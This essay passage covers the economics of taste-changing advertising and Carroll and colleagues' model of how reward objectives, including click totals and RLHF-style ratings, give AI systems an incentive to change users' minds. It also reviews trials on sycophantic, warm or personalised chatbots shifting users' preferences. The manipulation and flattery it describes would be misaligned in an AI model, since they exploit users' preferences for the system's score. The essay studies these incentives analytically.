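Hayek describes people who find out what they want by looking at what their neighbours do and at goods displayed in shops, catalogues and advertisements, and then choosing what they like best. A recommender that adapts to each user can supply the display and much of the neighbours' example. It picks the songs a listener hears, and it may also pick which of her friends' favourites she sees. Hayek's two safeguards, the display and the neighbours' example, came from outside the producer's control, but they reach this listener partly through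 the producer's own system.

Advertising in 1961 was also much the same for everyone, so a rival could read a poster and answer it, and a man who liked the poster would meet plenty of people who didn't. A system that deals with one listener at a time can try many approaches and keep the few that work on her. Her friends may never see any of them, so neither they nor a competitor would know what to answer.

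She can still switch to another service, which protects her if the services influence her in different ways. But if they all earn their money from hours of listening, competition will favour whichever is best at keeping her listening. As with the potatoes, competition then affects which supplier she uses but does not stop the habit from growing.

None of this determines what she wants. She also has a family, a job and a radio in the kitchen, and her tastes may be hard to shift. How far AI systems have actually changed their users is an empirical question. But a system could raise its score by having a slight, steady influence on millions of people, without determining what any of them wants. Hayek's answer weakens as a person hears about music from fewer unconnected sources, and is weakest when there is only one.

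### A shirt worth £25 or £70

If a producer does change people's tastes, economists have to decide which tastes to measure by before they can say whether the change leaves people better off. In an example with invented prices, one of Galbraith's silk shirts costs £40 to make. A man would have paid at most £25 for it before the firm ran a campaign costing £10 per customer. Afterwards he would pay up to £70, and he buys it for £60.

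| | By his old tastes | By his new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the shirt to him | £25 | £70 |
| Cost of making it | £40 | £40 |
| Cost of the advertising | £10 | £10 |
| Gain to buyer and firm together | −£25 | +£20 |

The firm makes £10 in either case. The man loses £35 by his old tastes and gains £10 by his new ones.

Tremblay and Tremblay (2012), in *Advertising and Welfare*, would judge a consumer's welfare by his old tastes if the advertising merely persuaded him and by his new ones if it informed him. Someone who learns from an advertisement that broccoli is healthy was already getting that benefit from eating it, so his new valuation was correct even before the advertisement appeared. This rule is sensible, but we can apply it only if we know whether the advertising persuaded or informed the consumer. It also works less well for acquired tastes. Daniel slept through parts of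 his first jazz concert, so it would be odd to value that concert by the love of jazz he has learned since.

In *Advertising and Welfare* (1978), Dixit and Norman seemed to have found a way to avoid choosing which tastes to judge by. They concluded that firms advertise too much even if we judge by the tastes people have after the advertising, and even if we count the firms' profits as a benefit. Bagwell's *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (2003) sets out their reasoning for a monopoly whose advertising raises its price.

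Suppose one firm sells silk shirts in a town of 1,000 people, and each shirt again costs £40 to make. The keenest person would pay £100, the least keen would pay nothing, and the rest are spread evenly in between. The firm makes the most profit by charging £70, at which it sells 300 shirts. It then buys a little more advertising, which raises the most each person would pay by 2 per cent. Its best price becomes £71, and it sells about four more shirts. Before the cost of the advertising, its profit rises by about £420, of which £300 comes from the higher price on the original 300 shirts and £120 from the new sales. A firm that wants the highest profit keeps buying advertising until the last batch only just pays for itself, so suppose this is the last batch and it costs £420.

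The four extra shirts are worth about £120 more to their buyers than they cost to make. The other £300 merely passed from customers to the firm, which spent it on advertising. The town as a whole is therefore about £300 worse off. In symbols, with W for the total benefit, Π for profit, D for the number of shirts sold before the change and P for the price,

ΔW ≈ ΔΠ − D × ΔP

The last batch of advertising leaves profit unchanged (ΔΠ = 0), so only the loss remains. It hardly matters whether we use the buyers' tastes from before or after the campaign, because the four new buyers valued the shirt at just under £70 before it and just over £71 after. The result depends on the price going up, and Bagwell reports mixed evidence on whether advertising raises prices. Dixit and Norman found that competition between firms, which Hayek relied on, may lead to too much advertising even when prices fall,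 because each firm counts the customers it takes from the others as a gain.

Shapiro (1980), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, showed that the argument can fail when there is more than one consumer. The argument depends on the shirts having already gone to the people who would value them most by the new tastes. This is true in the town because the advertising raises everyone's valuation by the same percentage. It would not be true if the firm spent the money turning one indifferent man into an enthusiast who would pay £90. His purchase would bring a large gain by his new tastes and a large loss by his old ones, so the result would again depend on which tastes were used to measure it.

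Fisher and McGowan (1979), in another comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that Dixit and Norman had left out any satisfaction people get from the advertising itself. A shirt may carry more prestige once everyone has seen the advertisements, even for people who would have bought it anyway. In the town, the original 300 buyers now value their shirts at £1.70 more on average, or £510 in all. They pay only £300 more, so they gain £210. On this reckoning the firm advertises too little, although its prices, costs and sales are the same as in the earlier calculation.

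This calculation values what buyers had before by their old tastes and what they have now by their new ones. It would favour Elsa's cult, because a drug that makes every record sound better would count as a benefit to her. Alston, Chalfant and Piggott (1997), in *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, report Dixit and Norman's reply that the real issue was whether people have preferences about advertising itself or whether advertising merely shifts their preferences among goods. Dixit and Norman suspected that some economists would choose the first view because they disliked the implications of the second. Alston and colleagues, who were studying meat advertising in Australia, thought the dispute unhelpful for their purposes because advertising shifts demand curves on either view.

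Schmalensee (1982), in *Advertising and Market Structure*, considers advertising that does not change the price. In this case, a monopoly advertises too much if people's true tastes are those they would have with no advertising, and too little if their true tastes are those they would have after unlimited advertising. Schmalensee calls the conclusion that it advertises too much circular, because it rests on the assumption that advertising pushes demand beyond what true tastes would justify.

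This matters for a seller who can treat each customer differently. Bagwell notes that an ordinary monopoly may advertise too little because it can't collect all the extra value it creates. A firm that targets its advertisements and charges different groups different prices can collect more of that value, so it is more likely to advertise the right amount, as judged by the new tastes. Such a firm would charge the man in the first example nearly £70 and keep almost the whole £20 gain, though he would lose nearly £45 as judged by his old tastes. The firm would then have good reason to look for more men like him.

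### Would anyone pay to see the advertisement?

Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, avoid choosing between old and new tastes by holding tastes fixed, as Stigler and Becker had done. They treat an advertisement as one more thing that people consume. A person's satisfaction can then be written as U(x, A, z), where x is the number of shirts, A is the amount of advertising and z is everything else. Advertisements and shirts are complements if

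∂²U/∂x∂A > 0

which means that more advertising increases the satisfaction from one more shirt. Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes* quotes Murphy's comparison with films and popcorn, each of which makes people want the other. The theory also fits a psychological study in which people paid more attention to advertisements for a car after they had bought it.

An advertisement is a good if people would pay to see it, and a bad if someone has to pay them to put up with it. A bad can still sell shirts. Becker and Murphy think that many advertisements work by making people anxious, envious or guilty, much as a divorce may lead someone to drink more. Suppose we could measure a man's satisfaction in pounds, and that he sees either an advertisement that makes the shirt glamorous or one that makes him ashamed of his old clothes:

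| | No advertisement | Glamour | Shame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction without the shirt | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Satisfaction with the shirt, before paying | 125 | 170 | 120 |
| Most he would pay for it | £25 | £70 | £70 |
| Where he ends up if the price is £60 | 100 (doesn't buy) | 110 | 60 |

Both advertisements raise the most he would pay for the shirt from £25 to £70, and the firm can't tell them apart from its sales records. Once he has seen either advertisement, he is £10 better off buying the shirt than not buying it. But the one that shames him leaves him £40 worse off than if he had never seen it, even though his tastes, in Becker and Murphy's sense, haven't changed.

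In *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, Quiggin (2006) used Becker and Murphy's theory to defend Galbraith, after an obituary had suggested that Chicago economists had refuted him. Quiggin compares advertisements to the salted nuts that a bar gives away to sell beer. An advertisement can likewise increase sales by making people discontented with what they own. Quiggin argues that most advertising is a bad by Becker and Murphy's own test, since viewers sit through it only to see the programmes. He considers billboards worse, because nobody compensates the people who have to look at them, and he proposes a tax on billboards.

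The man who feels ashamed of his clothes fits Galbraith's argument well. The firm lowers his satisfaction and then charges him £60 to restore part of it. Quiggin's general point about television supports Galbraith less, because an irritating advertisement may still lead someone to a product they will enjoy for years.

Willingness to pay also does little to separate good changes in taste from bad ones. Finley happily watched one jazz video after another, so the videos pass the test, however they changed Finley's tastes. A bored pupil might pay to escape the poetry lesson that Hayek approves of. Becker and Murphy could reply that the pupil would gladly stay if he knew how much he would later enjoy poetry. But as Quiggin points out, their kind of model assumes that consumers know how their tastes may change, and the pupil doesn't.

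Sometimes we can tell that a change in tastes has left someone worse off without choosing between his old tastes and his new ones. Steedman describes a trader who uses up some of his own goods to change what his customer wants. Suppose a grower has 100 apples and a baker has 100 loaves, and without promotion they would swap 40 apples for 40 loaves. If the grower uses 5 apples for promotion, the baker becomes keener on apples and gives 45 loaves for 30 of them. The grower ends up with 65 apples and 45 loaves instead of 60 and 40, and the baker with 30 apples and 55 loaves instead of 40 and 60. The baker has less of both, so he is worse off by both his old tastes and his new ones.

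Most cases are less clear, because the customer gets more of one thing and less of another. Steedman supposes that one outcome is slightly better than another by a person's well-informed preferences, but far worse by the preferences they would otherwise have had. He asks how to combine the two rankings, and thinks that to answer, economists must consider how people came to have their preferences as well as what those preferences are.

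## Why does rewarding good reactions reward changing the audience?

Anyone training software to please people has to settle how to weigh a person's old tastes against their new ones, a question an economist can leave open. Training needs a single number to increase, and any way of calculating that number determines whose tastes count. Many systems add up people's reactions as they come in. Carroll and colleagues modeled a system that was very good at increasing such a total, and found that it could often do best by changing the people who react.

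Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, had already made the point informally in his book *Human Compatible*. In a passage that Ashton and Franklin quote, he writes that a recommendation algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", which here is the user's mind. With the model, we can work out when modifying the user's mind would raise the system's score, and by how much.

### One reward function for each state of mind

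The usual model of a task for a learning system is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to the step. The system has to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. In chess, the states are positions, the actions are moves, and a win might earn a reward of 1.

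A win at chess is worth 1 however the players behave, but what a song is worth to a listener can depend on what she has been hearing lately. The Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process of Carroll and colleagues allows for this. It has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the outside world, Θ is the set of mental states the person can reach, and A is the set of actions the system can take. T gives the probability of each next pair (s′, θ′), given the current s and θ and the system's action. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. An action can therefore change both the world and the person, who may then score the same event differently than before.

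The mental state θ includes anything that affects the person's scores, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Informally, R_θ is the reward function that the best available method of learning preferences would infer for someone in state θ. A man who has just had breakfast will give a second breakfast a low score, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that this should count as a change in his reward function. But existing methods can't cleanly separate appetite from taste, so a system trained with them would have to treat the two alike.

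Stigler and Becker would probably prefer a single, fixed reward function that takes θ as an input, which is how they treated musical skill. Carroll and colleagues prove that one can always rewrite the problem this way, but only after deciding which of the person's mental states to use in judging each step, and the rewriting doesn't help with that decision.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. The outside world has only one state, so only Bob's mind changes. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The rewards for doing nothing in this table come from another of the paper's examples, which Carroll and colleagues call mathematically indistinguishable from Bob's.

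| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob (θ_natural) | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob (θ_influenced) | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob wants the system never to show him such material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob wants it always to do so, even if he stopped being one. Over three steps, original Bob would give 30 points to a system that left him alone and −300 to one that kept showing him the material. Converted Bob would give −300 to the first system and 300 to the second. In the model, this is called normative ambiguity, which means that no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

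Left alone, Bob stays in his natural state throughout, so showing him the material counts as influence. Let ξ^θ be the sequence of mental states (θ₀, …, θ_{H−1}) that a person passes through, where H is the number of steps the system plans for, known as its horizon. An objective creates an incentive for influence if

P(ξ^θ | π*) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop) for every optimal policy π*

Maximizing this objective requires changing how the person's mind would otherwise develop. The definition doesn't require the system to intend this. If a designer rewarded a system only for acting at random, and random actions happened to change people, the objective would still count as creating an incentive to change them.

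The definition requires a policy of doing nothing, and it isn't always obvious what that would be. A news service, for example, has to show its readers something. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive choice in their example of such a service, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran, who also measure influence against a baseline policy, think the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development.

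### Adding up reactions as they happen

The real-time reward objective scores each step by the mind the person has at that step:

U_RT = Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

This sounds respectful because the person living through each moment gets to judge it. A recommender maximises roughly the same thing if its designers use reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to train it to increase total clicks, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

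For Bob the totals run as follows.

| Step | Who reacts to the conspiracy theories | His reaction | Total so far | Total if the system had done nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original Bob | −100 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | Converted Bob | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | Converted Bob | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | Converted Bob | 100 | 200 | 40 |

A system that plans only one or two steps ahead will leave Bob alone. One that plans three or more steps ahead does better by converting him, and over ten steps it would earn 800 points instead of 100. This is because Bob's objection counts only once, before he is converted, while his approval counts at every later step. Bob really does like the material by then, so the system isn't exploiting a faulty measurement, unlike Larson's model, which learned to add "Haha!" to its replies.

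A defender of the objective could accept all this and still say that Bob should be converted if that gives a higher total reward, since he would be more satisfied. Carroll and colleagues answer that this defence assumes that rewards can be added over time and that 100 points from converted Bob mean the same as 100 points from original Bob. It isn't clear how anyone would establish the second assumption. Original Bob might object to conversion so strongly that he wants the penalty to grow with the length of the plan. Converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the exchange could continue indefinitely.

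The objective can also favour a change that the person opposes both before and after it. One set of numbers in the paper's appendix would fit a comedy club that can ply a customer with drinks:

| | Just perform | Perform and push a drink |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sober | 5 | 0 |
| Customer drunk | 25 | 20 |

Suppose a drink makes a guest drunk for the next round only. When sober, he gives the club 5 points for a round of performing and 0 for a round of pushing drinks. When drunk, he gives 25 and 20. If he starts sober and the club only performs, it earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 points over three rounds. If it pushes drinks in the first two rounds and performs in the third, it earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Yet he would prefer the evening without drinks whether he judged all three rounds by his sober scores (15 to 5) or by his drunk scores (75 to 65). The club earns more by pushing drinks only because he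 gives higher scores when drunk.

The real-time objective is harder to defend here than in Bob's case, because the customer wants the same thing from the club whether sober or drunk. Someone who cares only about total enjoyment could still defend it, but would have to overrule what the customer wants either way.

### Why a long enough plan pays for the change

Converting Bob puts the system 110 points behind at the first step, because it loses 100 points instead of gaining 10. At each later step it gains 90 points more than it would by leaving him alone, so it is ahead after two more steps. A larger initial loss would only have delayed the point at which it came out ahead.

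Carroll and colleagues turn this into a theorem. It applies where a person has two possible mental states, there are finitely many states of the world, and every action has a certain outcome. The system can bring about the change by taking a particular action in a state it is able to reach, and nothing can reverse the change afterwards. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an unlimited run. If some policy satisfies

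r̄(after the change) − r̄(the best possible without the change) > ε

for some positive number ε, then the real-time objective creates an incentive for influence at every sufficiently long horizon.

The proof describes a policy that beats every policy that leaves the person alone. It takes the quickest route to the state where the change is possible, makes the change, and then acts as well as it can. It loses a fixed amount on the way, but over a long run of h steps its lead exceeds ε × h, so the early loss stops mattering.

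Suppose a music service lost 1,000 points by changing a listener's taste, then gained one extra point per step. The gains would make up for the loss after about 1,000 steps, or within a year at three songs a day. Later gains would also make up for the early loss if a teacher's pupil had a difficult first term but enjoyed books slightly more ever after. The theorem depends only on the averages, so it covers good changes as well as bad ones.

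The theorem's conditions are fairly narrow. Bob's case doesn't meet them, because he reverts when the system stops, although the arithmetic works the same way. The theorem also counts distant rewards in full. If the system counted each step's reward half as much as the previous step's, the later gains from converting Bob would total only 90 points, less than the 110 it loses at the start, and it would do better to leave him alone.

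Unlike Bob, people can also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to keep their preferences from shifting too far. If Bob's resistance made nine in ten attempts fail, the system would need ten attempts on average and would lose about 1,100 points making them. It would recover those points about 13 steps after the conversion. Such resistance delays the gain from influence but doesn't remove the incentive, unless Bob stops using the service altogether.

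The theorem describes the best possible policy, but real training may never find it. Recommenders often learn from records of what an earlier version showed people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the method YouTube tested can't estimate the effect of a video that the earlier version had no chance of showing. In live tests, the reported effects on watch time were below one per cent. These results don't show whether anyone's tastes changed, which would require studies of real users.

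### Why a short plan doesn't prevent it

Since Bob is safe from a system that looks only two steps ahead, an obvious remedy is to keep the horizon short. This prevents slow cultivation as well as slow manipulation. If training never rewards a system for anything that happens more than five steps later, the system won't learn to run a ten-step campaign of persuasion or to teach a difficult idea over ten steps.

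Some manipulation, such as clickbait, remains even when a system looks only one step ahead. Suppose a trusting reader gives an ordinary news story 5 points and a misleading headline 8, but once a headline has fooled him, he stops trusting the service and gives everything 1 point. A system that looks one step ahead will choose the misleading headline on the first day, because 8 is more than 5. Over ten days it earns 17 points, 8 on the first day and 1 on each of the other nine, whereas ordinary news would have earned it 50.

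In this example, a longer horizon helps because it brings the reader's lost trust into the calculation. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a system that plans for exactly ten days would score highest by serving news for nine days and clickbait on the tenth, for 45 + 8 = 53 points, because its calculation leaves out everything after that. A system that replans every day, always looking several days ahead, never reaches the last day of its plan, so it keeps serving news.

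Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait may also make slower kinds of influence worthwhile, such as encouraging a compulsive habit. Some influence is worthwhile only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's examples, influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on as its effect wears off, while doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who didn't know these numbers would have no way of choosing a safe horizon.

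It can even be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but based on how long it predicted the user would keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on the data it generates, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the policy a long-term planner would have chosen. This happens because each new version learns which choices led to long sessions under the previous version and makes those choices more often. In practice, the predictions may be poor and users' circumstances keep changing, so the system tends toward that policy but may not reach it.

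### Asking for a verdict at the end

People often judge an experience better in hindsight. Daniel thought his first jazz concert dull, and later had a much better idea of what he had slept through. The final-reward objective takes this seriously by judging every step with the mind the person ends up with:

U_final = Σ R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

This formula differs from the real-time formula only in replacing θ_t with θ_H, the person's mental state after the last step. This removes Bob's only protection against systems with short horizons. A system that takes a single step scores 10 for leaving him alone and 100 for showing him the conspiracy theories, because he has already changed by the time he gives his verdict and the original Bob's −100 is never counted. Over three steps, the scores are 30 and 300.

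Carroll and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training language models on human ratings, resembles this objective. People compare finished responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they will choose, and training pushes the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. Because raters choose after reading, a response that flatters them, sounds authoritative or leaves out something awkward has already had its effect when they decide.

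The comparison is simplified: it treats each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate step and assumes the reader's opinion can change at every step. Carroll and colleagues concede that this stretches the idea of a change in preferences. They also have to assume that raters start every response in the same frame of mind, as if they had forgotten the previous one. Their broader argument about learned rewards also requires that the training data contain enough information about the person giving feedback, that different people's minds change in the same way, and that training covers the kinds of people the system will later interact with.

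If we treat a whole reply as one step instead, the same training looks more like rewarding replies that please the person as they are now, regardless of the next exchange. This is one of the six other objectives the paper compares. The raters are also often employees judging conversations they took no part in. In that case, training directly rewards influence on the raters, and any effect on the eventual users is a separate question.

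So the resemblance is loose, but it draws attention to the timing of a rating. If users give a thumbs-up after each reply, and training increases the total over a conversation, the objective is close to real-time reward. If they rate the conversation once, at the end, it is closer to final reward. A designer might choose the single rating because it seems more considered, but that would give the system more to gain from changing the user's mind before the rating.

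Someone who thinks Bob should be left alone could go back to judging everything by his original tastes, at the risk of lock-in. But some people who aren't conspiracy theorists also have numbers like Bob's.

### The same numbers as a music lesson

Imagine a listener who likes pop songs and has an AI system that can either leave her with them or play her Bartók's string quartets. At first she can't stand the quartets. By the next step she loves them and finds it a real loss to go without them.

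| Reward | Bob | The listener |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Left alone, before conversion | Left with her pop songs, before she likes Bartók |
| −100 | Shown conspiracy theories, before conversion | Played a quartet, before she likes Bartók |
| 100 | Shown more of them, after conversion | Played a quartet, once she loves Bartók |
| −100 | Left without them, after conversion | Left without the quartets, once she loves Bartók |

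Her running reward totals are −100, 0 and 100, against 10, 20 and 30 for pop songs, so introducing her to Bartók earns more reward from the third step, as converting Bob did. Many people would say that the system corrupted Bob and educated her. Nothing in the model supports that distinction, because the two cases have the same states, actions, changes of mind and rewards, and differ only in their labels.

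Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is scrolling on her sofa and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. If we think the trainer should nudge Diana and the other system should leave Bob alone, no general rule based only on the structure of the model will be right about both. A rule based on the earlier self's preferences protects Bob but leaves Diana on the sofa, while the real-time and final-reward rules lead to Diana exercising but also to Bob becoming a conspiracy theorist.

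One response is to deny that the verdicts differ. Diana may have good reasons for wanting to be left in peace, and the paper raises the worry that nudging her would be paternalistic. By the same reasoning, nobody should play Bartók to a woman who has asked for pop songs. That position is consistent, but it also implies that Hayek's schoolteacher should stop reading poetry to bored pupils.

A stronger reply is that the model leaves too much out. Conspiracy theories are usually false, so Bob has been misled by his conversion in a way the listener hasn't. A designer could score each step by what Bob would say if his beliefs were accurate, and that might well remove the 100 points. Carroll and colleagues agree that a fuller description could in principle separate such cases, but they doubt anyone could collect everything relevant from people and turn it into correct rewards.

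Correcting false beliefs isn't enough when it comes to taste. A woman who has learned to follow the four instruments in a Bartók quartet, as in Stigler and Becker's model, could have the same scores as a woman whose cult drugs her whenever the quartet is played. Neither needs to believe anything false about Bartók, so there is no error to correct.

Daniel wanted her taste to change, and Elsa presumably didn't want hers changed by drugs. Knowing this would help distinguish the two cases, but the model's reward functions score what happens at each step and have no direct way of scoring a move from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, in future work. Collecting more ratings of the music wouldn't help, since the model already assumes that the system knows every score either woman would give, before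 and after the change.

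## Have AI systems changed what their users prefer?

The example in which a system converts Bob to conspiracy theories assumes that the system can change his mind. Finding out whether real systems change people takes experiments. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to daily prompts on personal topics, daily prompts on other topics, or conversations about anything they liked. On the first and last days, they asked participants whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with a chatbot, a human or both.

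| Daily conversations | Would choose AI, day 1 | Would choose AI, day 28 | Would choose a human, day 1 | Would choose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Many more people would choose AI after a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT, while slightly fewer would after a month of non-personal ones. Both groups used the chatbot over the same period, so neither time nor familiarity with it explains the difference. Most people would still choose a human, and at least 15% of the personal group named both a human and AI.

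### Moved, caused, rewarded

One could make three separate claims about a result like this: that people's preferences changed, that the system caused the change, and that training had rewarded the system for causing it. A teenager's taste in music will change whether or not she uses a recommender. A chatbot built to answer questions may be such good company that people come to want to talk to it, even though training had not rewarded it for making them want that.

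The trial gives fairly good evidence that people's preferences changed, but it measured only whom they said they would choose, not whom they turned to the next time something went wrong.

The experiment also gives evidence about the cause, because participants were randomly assigned to personal or non-personal conversations. But dropouts and exclusions reduced the sample from 2,539 people to 981. Among those who remained, 31.6% of the personal group would already have chosen AI on day 1, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Perhaps people who disliked confiding in a chatbot were more likely to leave the personal group. After Shi and colleagues adjusted for participants' initial answers, the odds of choosing AI at the end were still about three times as high in the personal group, but this adjustment can't correct for unmeasured differences between the groups.

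The trial provides no evidence about the effects of reward because the researchers varied the topic of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, not how OpenAI had trained the model.

### A new preference or a new opinion?

People may also choose AI more often because they have found it better than they expected, even if what they prefer hasn't changed.

Two shorter experiments in the same paper suggest that much of the change could be of this sort. In them, 944 people spent five minutes typing about a recent emotional experience, either to an AI told to be empathetic or to a stranger given the same instructions. Afterwards, those who got the AI rated its emotional support about one point higher, on a seven-point scale, than they had expected. Those among them who had asked for a human now rated the AI's support as highly as the people who had asked for an AI had expected to at the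 start. They may still have wanted someone to listen without judging them, and changed their minds only about where to get it.

The definition of influence that compares a person's path with and without the system counts changes in belief as well as changes in preference, because it treats beliefs as part of the person's state of mind. The difference matters more for taste. If ChatGPT only corrected users' mistaken opinion of it, it is hard to see why anyone would object.

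In these experiments, people chatted for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Asked whom they would talk to next time, 70.1% of those who had chatted with an AI chose AI, against 45.5% of those who had chatted with a human. This gap mostly reflects a shift towards humans in the second group. The group sizes that Shi and colleagues report show that about 68% of the people assigned to an AI had wanted one beforehand, as had about 62% of those assigned to a human. So the AI group moved about 2 points towards AI, while the human group moved about 17 points towards humans, though the before and after questions differed slightly in wording.

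### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but someone can check their phone more and more while enjoying it less and less. Anyone scoring a system by its users' reactions can use a rating after each conversation, which is closer to measuring liking, or a count of return visits, which is closer to measuring wanting.

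Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured both in two trials with 3,534 people in Britain. They found a direction in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user. They then made five versions of the model by adding or subtracting this direction in different amounts. The warmest version joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and showed interest in the user's life, while the coldest was formal and distant.

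In the larger trial, 2,028 people talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined which version they got, whether they discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, the warm versions' ratings fell about 3 points and the cold versions' rose nearly 4, so people's growing interest in the cold versions narrowed the gap as much as their tiring of the warm ones did.

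After a month, people who had talked to a warm version of the model scored about 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future than those who had talked to a cold one, adjusting for their answers at the start. Emotional conversations raised this intention by 7.5 points compared with political ones. In the single-conversation trial, neither effect was detectable a month later. A month with a warm model did not improve users' emotional and social health.

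The decoupling of wanting from liking is real but modest. People still liked the warm versions better than the cold ones on the last day, so those who wanted more AI company had not come to dislike it. Sadness at the end of conversations, Kirk and colleagues' main measure of attachment, grew faster with the warm versions. But it rose with all versions, mostly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose daily access.

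People's individual trends also varied a good deal around the averages. Some 45.2% came to like and want the AI more, 18.1% came to like and want it less, and 13.8% liked it more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which is the worrying pattern. By the paper's estimate, one extra person falls into that last group for every 23 given a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional.

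Attachment and the wish for AI companionship peaked with a moderately warm version, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers placed 100 commercial and open models on the same warmth scale, and the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from neutral to that peak.

### Flattery and familiarity

A sycophantic assistant affirms whatever its user thinks. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about personal dilemmas, many of which involved doing something unwise. All three assistants ran on the same model.

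Each week people rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their assistant and to close friends and family. They kept rating friends and family higher, but the gap was 0.37 points narrower, on a seven-point scale, with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted, so it doesn't look like a taste for flattery that grew week by week. The first survey asked about chatbots in general and the later ones about the person's own assistant, so the results allow a comparison between the groups but don't measure how much anyone's preference changed.

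A second finding is harder to explain as a good opinion of a particular product. People with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for the neutral group), though they spent no less time with them. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure in advance as exploratory. Their analysis links the difference to how people compared the assistant with the people around them. The neutral group felt clearly better understood by those people than by the assistant, while the sycophantic group felt almost equally understood by both. Hume thought that a person used to fine painting finds crude painting painful to look at. If this result holds up, an endlessly agreeable assistant made ordinary listeners seem slightly worse without being a better listener itself.

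*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a chatbot has more influence on people when it has information about them. The 992 participants sought advice about their relationships from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's kept information from earlier sessions, and a third's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, rated it as more competent and useful, and grew readier to take its advice. By the end they also thought it more acceptable to seek friendship or care from a chatbot. Repeated exposure mattered, but personalisation made no detectable difference to how fast closeness or ratings of competence and usefulness grew.

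Most of those measures concern opinions of the chatbot. The closest to a preference is how comfortable people felt asking different advisers for help. After five days, people whose chatbot had no information about them, or only a memory of earlier sessions, had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts. People whose chatbot used the questionnaire did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a file of facts seems more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend, which is a reasonable guess.

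Every group in this study used a chatbot, so "exposure" here covers everything that happened over the five days. People who had spent the week thinking about their relationships without AI might also have answered differently by a sixth survey. The personalisation involved remembering details such as the name of a user's sister, whereas Hayek would be most troubled by a system that tries many approaches on each user and keeps whichever work. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that memory of past conversations made no difference to how much people liked a model.

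The trials in which people used a chatbot repeatedly all took their final measurements at or near the last session. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that researchers have little long-term evidence on how AI use affects people's autonomy, and find it hard to tell a short-term adjustment from a lasting change. A trial that ended on day 28 would not show whether someone who would confide in ChatGPT that day had gone back to calling her brother by day 60.

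### Songs, videos, stories and pictures

The evidence so far is about whom people want to talk to. There is little evidence that AI systems have changed people's taste in music, films or prose.

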